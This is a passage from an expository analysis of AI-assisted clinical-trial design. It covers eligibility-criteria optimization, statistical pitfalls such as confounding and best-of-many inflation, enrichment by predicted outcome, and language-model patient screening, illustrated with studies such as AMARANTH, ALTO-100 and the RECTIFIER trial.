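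Only 149 of the 9,014 patients had taken dapagliflozin, and the tree that sets the cut-off uses an outcome transformed to compensate for this imbalance. Survivors count as 0, patients who died without the drug as about −1, and patients who died on it as about +60. A few deaths among the 149 can therefore largely determine where the cut-off falls.

Across the whole cohort, the hazard ratio for death was 1.68 (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 3.41), compared with 0.83 in the real trial. The ratio was 0.20 in the group below the cut-off (47 dapagliflozin patients) and 6.68 in the group above it (102 dapagliflozin patients). When the team reran the emulation with the tree-derived criteria instead of the cut-off, the ratios were 0.18 and 2.13.

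The procedure was bound to produce dramatic numbers like these. It counted a candidate set of criteria as beneficial only if the hazard ratio was below 1 with a p-value below 0.05, and the final estimates came from the same records, so any group it selected would show a benefit. Li, Lee and colleagues acknowledge that repeated subgroup searches raise the risk of false positives, and they call for validation on other data. *The R.O.A.D. to clinical trial emulation* (2024) describes a more careful procedure. Its researchers also grew decision trees on an emulated trial, but the group that had run the real trial then tested the trees on its own data, which the researchers had never seen.

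All of this work uses similar methods, and a small change in the objective can reverse the effect on patients. In the invented lung cancer table, if the objective is the largest eligible pool with a hazard ratio no higher than 0.80, the software drops both criteria and people with brain metastases can enrol. If the objective is the lowest hazard ratio, the software keeps the brain metastases criterion and they can't enrol, even though the records and the emulation are the same. A sponsor could have good reasons for the second objective, such as a belief that the drug doesn't reach the brain. Choosing patients who are more likely to respond is a form of enrichment.

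### Errors that come from the records

Confounding occurs when something affects both which treatment a patient gets and how the patient fares. Propensity scores can adjust only for confounders that appear in the records. *From “negative” trial to positive clinical impact* (Li, Rajaganapathy and colleagues, 2026) emulated WARCEF, a trial that compared warfarin with aspirin in 2,305 people with heart failure and found no difference in deaths, with a hazard ratio of 1.01. In the Mayo Clinic's records from after July 2014, patients on warfarin died at 2.18 times the rate of patients on aspirin. Warfarin needs regular blood tests and dose changes, which the records captured badly, and doctors may also have been giving it to different kinds of patients by then.

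An optimizer that scores criteria on data like these will favour any criterion under which the patients on the drug happen to be healthier than the comparison group. A warning sign is that an emulation using the trial's original criteria fails to reproduce the trial's result. The dapagliflozin emulation is too imprecise for this check, because its confidence interval includes both a modest benefit and serious harm.

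The check isn't possible for a new drug, because there is no earlier trial to reproduce and nobody has taken the drug in routine care. Makgoeng and colleagues say their approach suits treatments that have been on the market for some time. A sponsor with an unapproved drug would have to score the criteria on older drugs and hope that the same patients respond to the new one.

Missing values cause a different problem, as the WARCEF emulation shows. The trial required a score of 4 or less on the modified Rankin scale, a measure of disability. Only 0.02% of the patients fell outside that range, so the criterion should have made almost no difference. But when the team required a recorded score, patients entered the cohort only after an assessment, which excluded anyone who died before having one. Among patients from before July 2014, the earliest death came in 2017, and the survival curve stayed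 flat for about the first 1,600 days, which is implausible for people with heart failure. A flat start like this is a sign that the criteria have removed the sickest patients. If early deaths are more common on one treatment than on the other, removing those patients will also shift the hazard ratio.

Even the way an analyst applies a criterion can change the result. Li, Rajaganapathy and colleagues found a hazard ratio for warfarin below 1 when they admitted only patients taking ACE inhibitors, a common type of heart drug, but above 1 when they admitted everyone and adjusted for ACE inhibitors statistically. An AI agent that can choose between these methods can therefore choose whether warfarin appears beneficial or harmful.

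The software can't score some criteria because the records lack the necessary information. *Target trial emulation in oncology* found that emulations based on patient registries or linked databases reproduced a median of 62% of a trial's eligibility criteria, compared with 20% for those based only on insurance claims and health records. The emulation of BOREAS covered 29 of its 47 criteria. If the software treats the other 18 as having no effect, it may drop a safety exclusion only because hospitals don't record the relevant measurement in a usable form.

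### The best of twenty candidates

Even with perfect records, chance can mislead an AI system that picks the eligibility criteria with the best estimated result. Suppose it compares 20 sets of criteria, and the drug works equally well under all of them. It estimates each log hazard ratio with a standard error of 0.10, which requires data on about 400 deaths. On average, the lowest of 20 independent estimates falls 1.87 standard errors below the truth, or 0.187 on the log scale. Since e^(−0.187) is 0.83, the hazard ratio for the winning set appears about 17% lower than it is.

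This inflation grows with the number of criteria sets searched. With 1,000 independent sets, the winner looks 28% better by chance, and with a million it looks 38% better. Twenty criteria that the software can each switch on or off make just over a million combinations. Real sets share many of their patients, so their estimates tend to rise and fall together and the inflation is smaller. If the correlation between estimates is 0.75, the winner among 20 sets looks about 9% better.

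The inflation carries over into the design of the next trial. Suppose the true hazard ratio is 0.80 under every set of criteria, but the winning set's estimate is 0.66. A sponsor who believes that estimate and wants 90% power will plan for about 250 events. The trial needs about 840, and with 250 its power is only about 42%. It would probably fail to show that the drug works, even though the sponsor optimized the criteria to help it succeed.

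The confidence interval for the beneficial criteria in the dapagliflozin study implies a standard error of about 0.67 for the log hazard ratio. With estimates that imprecise, the best of 20 independent sets of criteria would show a hazard ratio of about 0.29 even if the drug had no effect under any of them. The reported 0.18 is lower, but not by much given that uncertainty.

Trial Pathfinder's rule has the same weakness in a less obvious form. A criterion with no real effect has about an even chance of getting a negative Shapley value, and when it does, the software keeps it and the estimated benefit grows slightly. Makgoeng and colleagues recalculated the values on 1,000 random resamples of their data, which gives a fair idea of how uncertain each value is. But every resample comes from the same patients, so chance patterns in the original data carry over. The best remedy is to check the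 effect in new data. If it shrinks a lot, the original estimate was probably inflated.

### Criteria written by language models

Language models can draft eligibility criteria from text alone, without patient data. Knapen and colleagues describe AutoTrial, which writes criteria for a planned trial and lays out its reasoning step by step. In tests on more than 70,000 trials, its criteria were fluent, coherent and clinically accurate, but criteria with these qualities can still exclude people for no good reason.

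Das, Kero and colleagues (2026) tested a more limited kind of help in *POET*. They took 1,235 criteria from 344 registered trials, hid one at a time, and asked OpenAI's model GPT-4.1 to suggest what was missing. In some runs they also gave it the category, such as laboratory values. Another run of GPT-4.1 then scored each suggestion from 0 to 3 for similarity to the hidden criterion. Naming the category raised the average score from 0.54 to 1.39. The model did best on common criteria, averaging 1.77, but averaged only 0.50 on rare ones, where clinicians are most likely to need help.

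The score measures how closely a suggestion resembles what a sponsor once wrote, so the model loses marks for suggesting something better. Two clinicians also rated suggestions for 100 of the hidden criteria, but they used the same similarity scale, so their ratings have the same limitation. In one published example, an HIV trial required a CD4 count (a measure of immune function) below 250. GPT-4.1 proposed a count above 100, which scored as the best match among its ten suggestions. The real criterion would admit a patient with a count of 50 and exclude one with a count of 600, while the suggested criterion would do the reverse.

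Ro and Abbasi-Asl's RECITE system revises eligibility criteria instead of writing them from scratch. Its benchmark contains 11,913 cases from 5,735 trials. In each case, a model must revise the original criteria using a protocol document from the amended trial. The best models averaged about 3 out of 4 for agreement with the sponsor's actual revision, as scored by GPT-4o, which was itself one of those models. GPT-4o's scores agreed fairly well with those of ten human experts, but agreement was much weaker on the simpler question of whether a revision was acceptable.

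A match with the sponsor's revision shows that the model can follow the document. Sponsors amend criteria for many reasons, often because enrolment is slow, so the revision may not have improved the trial. Newer models would probably score higher on both POET and RECITE, but only by coming closer to what sponsors already do. For instance, the share of cardiovascular trials that exclude people with chronic kidney disease has risen from 66% to 79% over twenty years, so a model that imitated recent protocols perfectly would exclude them from about four in five such trials.

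Clinicians could instead judge each criterion without seeing the original, and say whom it protects and what evidence supports it. Their preferences would still be a proxy, since many of them learned from the same protocols, but they could at least prefer a new criterion to the original. Ro and Abbasi-Asl also built a tool that is a step toward this kind of review. It searches the medical literature for recommendations to broaden particular criteria and matches them to registered trials, and so far it has found 44 matches from five publications. RECITE cites the passage behind each change it proposes, so a reviewer can check the reason and disagree with it.

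## Selecting patients by predicted outcome

Most eligibility criteria are rules that a doctor can check one at a time, but a sponsor can also have a model predict how each candidate will fare and enrol only those whose predictions suit the trial. This is enrichment. FDA's *Enrichment Strategies for Clinical Trials to Support Determination of Effectiveness* (2019) defines it as using patient characteristics to select a group in which the trial is more likely to detect a drug's effect, if the drug has one.

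Prognostic enrichment selects patients who are likely to have the event the trial counts, such as a heart attack. Predictive enrichment selects patients who are likely to respond to the drug. A sponsor can also reduce variation unrelated to the drug, for example by leaving out people who would improve on a placebo or drop out. An AI system told to minimize the size of a trial could use any of these methods.

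### High-risk patients and the size of the benefit

Suppose a drug cuts everyone's risk of a heart attack by a fifth, a relative risk of 0.8. The table uses the sample-size formula from the group A example, with 80% power.

| | Patients at 15% risk | Patients at 5% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Risk on the drug | 12% | 4% |
| Absolute benefit | 3 points | 1 point |
| Patients treated to prevent one heart attack | 33 | 100 |
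| Participants needed per arm | about 2,000 | about 6,700 |

A sponsor will prefer the high-risk patients. But if they make up only 20% of the target population and everyone else has a 5% risk, the average benefit across the whole population is 1.4 points, less than half the benefit measured in the trial. The trial result overstates the typical patient's gain even though the drug has the same relative effect in everyone.

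This can change who should take the drug. Suppose it also causes a serious bleed in 1.5% of patients, whatever their heart risk, and a bleed is about as bad as a heart attack. Among a million patients in that 20/80 mix, treating only those at high risk prevents 6,000 heart attacks and causes 3,000 bleeds. Treating everyone prevents 14,000 heart attacks and causes 15,000 bleeds. The enriched trial would show a clear net benefit, but doctors who applied its result to all patients would do slightly more harm than good.

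A doctor can correct for this by applying the relative risk to each patient's own baseline risk, but only if the relative effect is constant across patients. It was not constant in the trials of enalapril for heart failure. The first trial, CONSENSUS, enrolled 253 very ill patients. 44% of those on placebo died within six months, and enalapril cut mortality by 40%. FDA notes that the relative effect was smaller in later trials of less ill patients, so applying the 40% reduction to those patients would have overstated the benefit.

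### From one biomarker to a score

The classic case of predictive enrichment uses a single biomarker. Trastuzumab targets HER2, a protein that about a quarter of breast cancers overproduce. In patients with those tumours, the drug extended survival by about five months. FDA estimates that a trial in all patients with metastatic breast cancer would have shown a gain of less than two months, which might not have justified the drug's risk of heart damage.

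How much a marker like this reduces the number of participants a trial needs depends heavily on how well the drug works in patients without the marker. If a quarter of patients have the marker and the drug does nothing for the rest, FDA calculates that an unselected trial needs 16 times as many participants as a trial in marker-positive patients. If the rest get half the benefit, the unselected trial needs only 2.6 times as many.

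A machine-learning score replaces the single marker with a number computed from many measurements. Such scores predate the current wave of AI. Investigators used a risk calculator called the Gail model to select 13,000 women for a trial of tamoxifen, which cut the risk of invasive breast cancer by 44%. The FDA then approved the drug for women the same calculator identified as high-risk. The selection rule worked in the clinic as well as in the trial, partly because any doctor could use it.

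Trial designers must first choose whether the score should predict a patient's risk or their response to treatment. Risk is relatively easy to predict because past patients' outcomes are on record. Predicting response is much harder because it requires estimating individual treatment effects, which raises the problems described in the previous section. Designers may therefore be tempted to train a model on risk and hope that it also predicts response.

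The next step is to choose a cut-off for selecting patients. In an invented example, 300 of every 1,000 patients respond to a drug and the others do not benefit. A lenient cut-off selects 90% of the responders and rejects half of the others, while a strict one selects half of the responders and rejects 90% of the others.

| Cut-off | Patients selected per 1,000 | Share who respond | Approximate trial size, relative to no selection | Responders left out |
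|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 30% | 100% | 0 |
| Lenient | 620 | 44% | 47% | 30 |
| Strict | 220 | 68% | 19% | 150 |

A system that minimizes the number of participants will choose the strict cut-off, which excludes half the people who could benefit. For a single marker such as HER2, there is at least a rough biological basis for setting the cut-off. A score from 0 to 1 usually has no natural break, so the cut-off depends on the objective.

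The sponsor must then decide whether to enrol anyone below the cut-off. FDA encourages sponsors to include some marker-negative patients in most trials meant to support approval. It makes exceptions if earlier studies have shown that those patients don't respond, or if there is a strong mechanistic reason to expect they won't. A machine-learning score will rarely have a mechanism as clear as HER2's, so the second exception should be hard to claim. The sponsor can randomize patients above and below the cut-off separately, size the trial for the effect above it, and enrol a smaller group below. That group will usually be too small to show firmly whether the treatment works below the cut-off, but it does provide an estimate of the effect there.

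A different design tests the score itself. Aggarwal and Bhatt describe TRANSFORM, a heart disease trial in which AI grades the plaque in participants' coronary arteries from CT scans. One arm receives ordinary care based on standard risk factors, while in the other the AI's grade determines how intensively doctors treat each person. If the AI-guided arm does better, that is direct evidence that acting on the score helps.

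FDA can approve a drug based on an enriched trial alone. Drugs tested with prognostic enrichment have usually been approved for the population studied, and FDA wants the label to list the groups the trial left out. FDA warns that a trial enrolling only marker-positive patients will overstate the drug's effectiveness in unselected patients, and it normally expects doctors to have access to an approved test for the marker. For a machine-learning score, that presumably means approving the software and keeping the version and cut-off used in the trial. A score that needs an expensive scan may select participants very well, but many doctors won't be able to use it, and some will prescribe the drug without it.

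### AMARANTH: a subgroup in a failed trial

AMARANTH tested lanabecestat, a drug that blocks an enzyme involved in producing beta-amyloid, the protein that accumulates in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. According to *Turning failure into success*, the trial enrolled about 2,200 people with mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia. It stopped early for futility. The drug lowered amyloid, but patients' thinking and memory declined about as fast as on placebo.

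Vaghari, Mohankumar and colleagues (2025), in *AI-guided patient stratification improves outcomes and efficiency*, re-analysed 1,354 of AMARANTH's participants. The team, which included employees of the drug company AstraZeneca, had trained a model on 256 people from a separate research cohort. The model used a scan for amyloid, the density of grey matter in a brain region important for memory, and a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's. In cross-validation, which tests a model on data held back from training, it was 91% accurate at separating people who stayed stable from people who declined. The team then used the model's score to divide the AMARANTH participants into slow and rapid progressors.

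Slow progressors on the higher dose declined 46% less over two years than those on placebo, as measured by CDR-SOB, a dementia rating scale (p = 0.016). The treatment had no significant effect on rapid progressors at either dose, or on slow progressors at the lower dose. On ADAS-Cog13, a test of memory and other abilities, slow progressors on the higher dose declined 39% less, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.37). The paper's introduction describes "significant treatment effects on primary trial outcomes", but its methods section lists ADAS-Cog13 as the primary outcome and CDR-SOB as a secondary one.

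This is a better analysis than the dapagliflozin search in the previous section, which used the same deaths to choose a group and to measure its benefit. The model was built on data from other people and sorted participants using only measurements taken before treatment, so the comparison within each group is still randomized. In a formal test, the drug's effect on CDR-SOB over time also differed between slow and rapid progressors, though only at p < 0.05.

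Chance alone could still easily produce a result like this. Two doses, two groups and two cognitive scales make eight comparisons with placebo. If the drug did nothing and the comparisons were independent, the probability that at least one would reach p = 0.016 is about 12%. The comparisons are correlated, so the true probability is somewhat lower. The published effect size and test statistic also imply that the 46% figure is based on only about 90 people across the two arms.

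This uncertainty also affects the proposed reduction in trial size. Vaghari and colleagues calculate that a trial in slow progressors would need 82 people per arm, compared with 762 for slow and rapid progressors together. They assume that the effect they found is the true one. If the true effect is half as large, a trial with 82 people per arm has only about a 37% chance of detecting it. A sensible sponsor would allow for this by planning for more than 300 per arm.

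Another of the paper's results is weaker evidence for the drug than it seems. The team recalculated the score after two years and found that 60% of slow progressors on placebo had become rapid progressors, compared with 33% on the higher dose. They take this as further evidence that the drug may slow the disease, but amyloid has the largest weight in the score and lanabecestat lowers amyloid, so the score would improve even if the drug did nothing for anyone's memory. This is a nearly pure case of causal Goodhart, because amyloid helped predict decline in people who weren't taking the drug, and the drug then changed amyloid directly.

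A post hoc subgroup in a failed trial can suggest a hypothesis and roughly how to test it, but it can't show that the drug works. The hypothesis here is reasonable, since treatment may well have to start before much of the damage is done. But the trial may have failed for other reasons. *Solving the 'Goldilocks problem' in dementia clinical trials with multimodal AI* lists several reasons why drugs can lower amyloid without helping cognition, including too small a reduction and the possibility that amyloid is a poor surrogate for the disease. It also names two similar drugs, verubecestat and atabecestat, that lowered amyloid without helping cognition. An inexpensive next step would be to apply the same score and cut-off to the data from those drugs' trials.

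If a new trial in slow progressors failed, the most likely fault would be in the predictor, because the score predicts decline well but doesn't predict response. A bad objective would have caused problems earlier, by selecting the wrong patients. Standard prognostic enrichment for a progressive disease selects the patients expected to decline most on placebo, and a system given that objective would have enrolled the rapid progressors, in whom the drug showed no cognitive benefit. The FDA notes in its guidance that patients who progress faster may respond less. If the new trial succeeded, sponsors could at least compare its results with AMARANTH's data on rapid progressors, a comparison most enriched trials can't offer.

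### ALTO-100: a marker that failed its test

Alto Neuroscience, a company that develops psychiatric drugs, tries to pick patients who will respond to its drugs, using brain recordings, cognitive tests and data from wearable devices. In an earlier trial, its drug ALTO-100 had looked promising in depressed patients with a particular result on memory tests. In October 2024, the company announced the results of a larger trial, in which 301 adults at 34 US sites took the drug or a placebo for six weeks. Staff assessed this memory marker before randomization, and the primary endpoint was the change on a standard depression scale.

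Patients with the marker did no better on the drug than on placebo, and the key secondary analyses showed no benefit either. The announcement gives no effect size. Fierce Biotech's *Alto's midphase depression trial falls flat* describes the trial as a chance for Alto to validate its model of drug development. The trial is a less direct test of AI, because the announcement calls the marker "memory based" and does not mention machine learning.

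The trial's objective looks sound. The trial had a placebo arm, an endpoint that regulators accept and a marker fixed in advance, and it tested whether the drug helps the patients the marker selects. Either the marker doesn't identify responders or no one responds to the drug. Comparing patients with and without the marker could help to separate these explanations, but the October announcement doesn't include that comparison.

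This is a prediction error, and the trial exposed it. FDA notes that in a trial designed to show that a drug beats its comparator, a poor predictive marker makes the required trial larger but does not raise the risk of a false positive. A sponsor with a bad predictor mostly wastes its own money and its participants' time. If the predictor is excellent but the objective is bad, the sponsor gets a positive trial, and the patients it left out may be worse off.

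(There is an exception for trials designed to show that a new drug is no worse than an old one. If the selected patients respond less to the old drug than patients in earlier trials did, a useless new drug can look equivalent.)

The following month, Alto Neuroscience (2024) reported a "clinically meaningful effect" in a pre-specified secondary analysis, and said that the marker did separate patients among those with confirmed drug compliance. Selecting patients by compliance makes the marker result hard to interpret, because people who take their pills reliably tend to have different outcomes even when the pills are placebos. For this reason, FDA considers it unacceptable to drop poor compliers after randomization. A blood test can confirm who took the drug but not who took a placebo, so the analysis may compare reliable patients on the drug with everyone on placebo. Suppose reliable patients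 improve by 12 points whatever they take, the others improve by 8, and 70% of patients are reliable. In that comparison, an inert drug would appear 1.2 points better than placebo.

Checking drug levels while a trial is still running and blinded avoids this problem, because staff can intervene without removing anyone from the analysis. Alto Neuroscience (2025) reported positive results from such blinded checks in its current ALTO-100 trial in bipolar depression. According to Syfrah (2024), which republishes trial registry entries, that trial's primary outcome is again the change in a pre-defined subgroup.

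That trial has no results yet. The company had expected them in the second half of 2026, but Quartr's *Alto Neuroscience (ANRO) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026) gives mid-2027, with results for another drug, ALTO-300, due in the first half of 2027. Fierce Biotech's *Alto misses primary efficacy endpoint in phase 2 depression trial* reported that a third drug, ALTO-203, missed its primary endpoint in a trial with 69 participants. Alto Neuroscience (2025) then said it had identified a patient selection marker from that trial. Because the trial was so small, the marker needs the same kind of test that the ALTO-100 marker failed.

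### Screening out placebo responders and dropouts

In trials for depression, pain and other conditions with fluctuating symptoms, many people improve on placebo. Some enrolled when their symptoms were unusually bad and would have improved anyway. Sponsors have long dealt with this by giving everyone a placebo for a few weeks and randomizing only those who remain ill. With a predictive model, they could skip this step and exclude likely placebo responders at the first visit.

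Selecting patients by predicted outcome can make a trial much smaller. Suppose 30% of patients improve whatever they take, and the drug helps a further 14%. Then 30% of the control arm and 44% of the drug arm improve, and the trial needs about 183 people per arm. If a model removes half of those who would improve anyway, and nobody else, the rates become 18% and 34%, and the trial needs about 107 people per arm. The apparent benefit rises from 14 to 16.5 percentage points, which is a modest overstatement compared with the reduction in trial size.

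But a real model will also remove people who would have needed the drug, because the same patient may respond at one time and not another. In one blood pressure trial that FDA describes, about a quarter of patients who had previously failed on a three-drug combination responded when investigators randomized them to take it again. A model may also learn that people with milder or more recent illness tend to improve on placebo, and so exclude most of them. Doctors will still prescribe the drug to many of those patients, even though the trial won't have measured its benefit or side effects in them.

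Predicted dropouts raise a similar problem. If 30% of participants stop the drug early and get no benefit from it, the average effect falls to 70% of its full size, and the trial needs about twice as many people. Lowering the dropout rate to 10% shrinks the trial by about 40%. The Physicians' Health Study, a long prevention trial, gave candidates an 18-week run-in and excluded about a third of them for reporting poor adherence. Those who remained reported 90% adherence over five years.

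That trial observed people's behaviour before excluding them, whereas a model has to infer it, probably from clues such as distance from the hospital, missed appointments, other illnesses and perhaps the type of insurance. FDA accepts excluding people who are likely to drop out for nonmedical reasons, and gives difficulty getting to the site as an example. A model trained on such clues could exclude many poor, rural or elderly patients without any rule that mentions income, place or age. The estimand changes too, because the trial now measures the effect of prescribing the drug to unusually reliable people.

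FDA warns that efforts to reduce variation can leave too little information about older people, people with several illnesses and people on several drugs. It also doubts that unrelated illnesses interfere with measuring a drug's effect. Yet it says sponsors who make these efforts would not ordinarily have to study the people they exclude, because it thinks the main questions about whether results generalize come from prognostic and predictive enrichment. That position is reasonable for a short placebo run-in that removes a few people, but less so for a model that scores every candidate and can remove a large share of them.

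Sponsors could use the same dropout model to decide which patients need a taxi, a home visit or more reminders. A system that counts only participants and predicted dropouts will exclude those patients instead, because its formula has no penalty for exclusion and taxis cost money.

### When a narrow first trial is a fair one

The enalapril trials are probably the best argument for enrichment. CONSENSUS showed a survival benefit in the sickest patients with 253 participants, whereas later trials, in milder heart failure and then in people with no symptoms, needed 2,000 to 4,000. Starting with the sickest patients produced an answer quickly and gave the drug first to those with the most to gain. Statin trials also began with high-risk patients, who had heart disease and very high cholesterol, and later included a trial of 17,802 people whose cholesterol was considered normal.

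FDA also points out that ordinary trials, which enrol everyone and report an average, lead doctors to treat many people who will get nothing from the drug. A sponsor that tries to find out who responds is at least working on that problem. If a broad trial would be too large for anyone to fund, a narrow one may be the only way for a useful drug to reach anybody.

This defence depends on doctors being able to apply the same selection outside the trial, which is harder with a proprietary score than with a history of heart attack. The protocol and the label need to state how the sponsor chose participants and, as FDA asks, what share of the people screened passed. Unless a good mechanistic argument or earlier data rules out a benefit below the cut-off, the trial should enrol some people below it. These conditions matter most for drugs that prevent events, because patients can't tell whether such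 a drug is working, as they can with a painkiller, and so don't know to stop taking it if it isn't.

Someone also has to run the next trial in a broader population. The enalapril trial CONSENSUS appeared in 1987, and the two follow-up trials appeared in 1991 and 1992. FDA says that later trials in lower-risk patients have generally found an effect, though often a smaller one. Once doctors prescribe a drug broadly, its sponsor has much less to gain from a trial that might show a smaller benefit. FDA can ask for studies in a broader population after approval. A sponsor that calls its narrow trial a first step could make that claim more credible by funding and registering the second trial before the first trial's results are released.

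## Finding and screening patients in health records

Staff usually find patients who meet a trial's eligibility criteria by reading health records, which is slow and expensive. *A systematic review of trial-matching pipelines using large language models* (Morrison, Sushil and Young, 2025) cites an estimate of $129 to $336 per enrolled patient. Much of the information they need is in free-text notes that an ordinary database search can't interpret reliably. Language models can read these notes, and *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* calls recruitment and eligibility checking the most mature use of AI in running trials.

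The usual objective is to find as many eligible patients as possible per hour of staff time. A system can do well on this objective by finding mainly the patients whose records are easiest to read.

### From criteria to a call list

Patient-trial matching software can search for patients who fit a trial or for trials that fit a patient. Either way, it first splits the eligibility text into separate criteria. For example, it breaks "No chemotherapy in the past six months" into a treatment, a time limit and a negation. Developers tune this step to agree with human annotators.

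The software then retrieves the passages of the record that seem relevant to each criterion, by matching words, meanings or both. This shortens the text that the language model has to process, which lowers the cost of running it. Morrison and colleagues warn that retrieval can lose the order of events, which matters when a criterion depends on when chemotherapy ended. Copied text is another hazard. Aggarwal and Bhatt cite an analysis in which the typical outpatient note was 59% redundant, so an old diagnosis may appear many times and its correction only once.

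Next, a language model judges whether the patient meets each criterion. Developers score the model by its agreement with clinicians. In *AI-Driven Patient Screening for Clinical Trials in Pancreatic Cancer*, three models disagreed with human reviewers more often on longer criteria.

A model can judge each criterion with high accuracy and still reject most eligible patients. If a trial has 20 criteria and the model judges each one correctly for 95% of eligible patients, only 36% of them will pass all 20, assuming the errors are independent. Developers therefore relax the requirement that patients pass every criterion. *Real-world validation of a multimodal LLM-powered pipeline* (2025) tested several rules based on the number or percentage of criteria met, but none gave an acceptable balance between missing eligible patients and flagging ineligible ones.

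Other systems rank their results. *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes TrialGPT 2.0, which ranks trials for a patient by a fit score from 0 to 100 and breaks ties by its confidence. If information is missing but staff could obtain it during screening, the system lowers its confidence and doesn't rule the patient out. This rule is sensible for choosing among one patient's trials, but in a system that ranks patients for one trial, it would put a patient with gaps in the record behind an equally suitable patient with a complete record.

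Finally, staff check the list and contact patients. They can correct the model's mistakes or adopt them. Oncology News' *Human–AI collaboration improves accuracy of oncology clinical trial pre-screening* describes a 2026 paper in which Parikh and colleagues ran a randomized evaluation on the records of 355 people with lung or colorectal cancer. Staff with AI help were 76.5% accurate, compared with 71.1% for staff alone, but took just as long, about 37 minutes per chart. In some areas, staff with AI help trusted the model too much.

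### Learning whom staff used to approach

A model learns from labels, which are examples of right answers. Morrison and colleagues found that developers who train their own matching models generally take labels from past enrolments, researchers' judgements or other language models. Past enrolments are convenient because hospitals already have them. But patients enrol only if they are eligible, someone notices them, someone invites them and they agree, so a model that predicts enrolment learns all four factors rather than eligibility alone.

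Suppose staff invited 40% of eligible patients who spoke English but only 10% of those who needed an interpreter, and both groups accepted equally often. A model that predicts enrolment perfectly will score the English speakers four times as high, although all of these patients are eligible. More training data of the same kind won't correct this difference.

Tests that use past enrolment as the answer key have the same flaw. Ni, Wright and colleagues (2015), in *Increasing the efficiency of trial-patient matching*, tested an automated screen on children with cancer. In a sample of 76 matches it proposed, 29 children had enrolled, an apparent precision of 38%. An oncologist then read the notes and found that five children counted as errors were eligible, which raised the figure to 45%. Childhood cancer is close to the best case for using enrolment as the answer key, because nearly all eligible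 children's families accept. Adults enrol far less often, so enrolment will usually be a less accurate measure of their eligibility.

*Scaling Clinical Trial Matching Using Large Language Models* (2023) used 523 past enrolments as the correct matches, after removing patients without enough structured information. Its results therefore don't measure how well the system finds people with sparse records.

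The best-documented case of a wrong label in health care is the care-management algorithm from the first section, which predicted cost when the health systems wanted to find illness. Obermeyer and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2019 that, at the score that automatically put patients forward for extra help, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. When the researchers trained new models, about 14% of the highest-scoring patients were Black with cost as the label, compared with about 27% when the label was the number of active chronic conditions.

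The researchers compared the labels by rescoring existing records, not by running a clinical trial. The same mechanism applies to trial recruitment when the label is past enrolment instead of cost, although the study's numbers do not.

A general-purpose language model can avoid the problem by judging eligibility without training on past enrolments. Fang and colleagues list this among TrialGPT 2.0's safeguards against bias. Clinicians' preferences still affect the matching, because the developers used clinicians' feedback to refine the system's local matching policies. In one hospital's cases, clinicians reviewed 339 trials that the system proposed and labelled 282 "eligible but not recommended", sometimes because the patient was frail or had other illnesses. That may well be good advice for the patient, but a system that learns to predict recommendations will pass over frail people whom the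 protocol allows in, and the trial's participants will be healthier than its criteria suggest.

### The RECTIFIER trial

The strongest evidence on AI screening comes from a randomized trial of RECTIFIER, the language-model system whose eleven-cent screening cost appears in the first section. Unlu and colleagues (*JAMA*, 2025) randomly assigned 4,476 patients in the Mass General Brigham health system to AI-assisted or manual screening for COPILOT-HF, a trial about putting recommended heart failure treatment into practice. In the AI arm, staff briefly checked the charts of patients RECTIFIER flagged as eligible, while staff in the manual arm read the charts themselves. The people who then phoned patients didn't know which method had identified each patient.

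The counts come from Mass General Brigham's *AI Screening for Heart Failure Clinical Trial Speeds Up Enrollment, Study Finds*, and the percentages in the first two rows come from HealthDay's *AI-Assisted Screening Tool Speeds Trial Eligibility Determination* (2025).

| | AI-assisted | Manual |
|---|---|---|
| Found eligible | 458 (20.4%) | 284 (12.7%) |
| Enrolled | 35 (1.6%) | 19 (0.9%) |
| Enrolled, as a share of those found eligible | 7.6% | 6.7% |

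The primary outcome was the time until staff established that a patient was eligible, and the AI arm's rate of doing so was 1.78 times the manual arm's. Most of the gain probably came from faster screening. In an earlier accuracy study that Aggarwal and Bhatt describe, RECTIFIER's sensitivity (the share of eligible patients it found) was 92.3%, and the staff's was 90.1%. That difference is much too small to explain why the AI arm found 458 eligible patients and the manual arm found 284. The screening period was fixed, so the staff in the manual arm probably ran out of time.

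The researchers also compared the race, gender and ethnicity of the patients who enrolled through each method and found no significant differences. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because only 54 people enrolled. If a group made up 30% of participants, its share would have to differ by about 25 percentage points between the arms to reach statistical significance. Comparing the 742 patients found eligible would be more informative, because a difference of about 7 points would be enough.

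Even a perfect match between the arms would only show that RECTIFIER finds the same kinds of patients as staff reading the same records, and both methods could miss the same people. The trial took place in a single health system, and three of its authors, including the lead author, held equity in a company called AIwithCare. Still, the trial was randomized and measured real enrolment, which is rare in this field.

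### What accuracy scores leave out

*Artificial intelligence in clinical trial participant recruitment and retention* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 121 studies published between January 2018 and June 2024 and pooled their results. Tools that screened individual patients had an average sensitivity of 91%, compared with 70% (confidence interval 52% to 84%) for tools that searched for groups of possible participants. Yin, Liu and colleagues advise treating these averages as descriptive because the studies differed so much. Signs of publication bias also suggest that some of the averages are too high. About 77% of the studies were retrospective, and fewer than half applied their tool to an actual trial.

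The meta-analysis pooled only measures of accuracy, such as sensitivity and precision, though some of the individual studies also measured time saved or the number of people enrolled. The pooled measures don't describe the patients or how closely they resemble the target population. Only about one study in six or seven addressed bias. One of these, FairPM, greatly reduced the differences between groups in a matching model with little loss of accuracy.

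A single sensitivity figure can hide differences between groups of patients. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 eligible patients, half have full records. The other half have thin ones, perhaps because they rarely see a doctor or use several hospitals that don't share data.

| | Full records | Thin records | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible patients | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Flagged by the system | 450 | 300 | 750 |
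| Sensitivity | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Share of the flagged group | 60% | 40% | 100% |

Patients with full records are half of the population but 60% of the list, an imbalance that can go unnoticed because the overall sensitivity of 75% seems acceptable. Reporting sensitivity by completeness of the record would reveal it. Precision would not, because 90% of the people flagged could be truly eligible in both groups. A breakdown by race would also miss it if thin records are equally common in every racial group, since sensitivity would be 75% in each.

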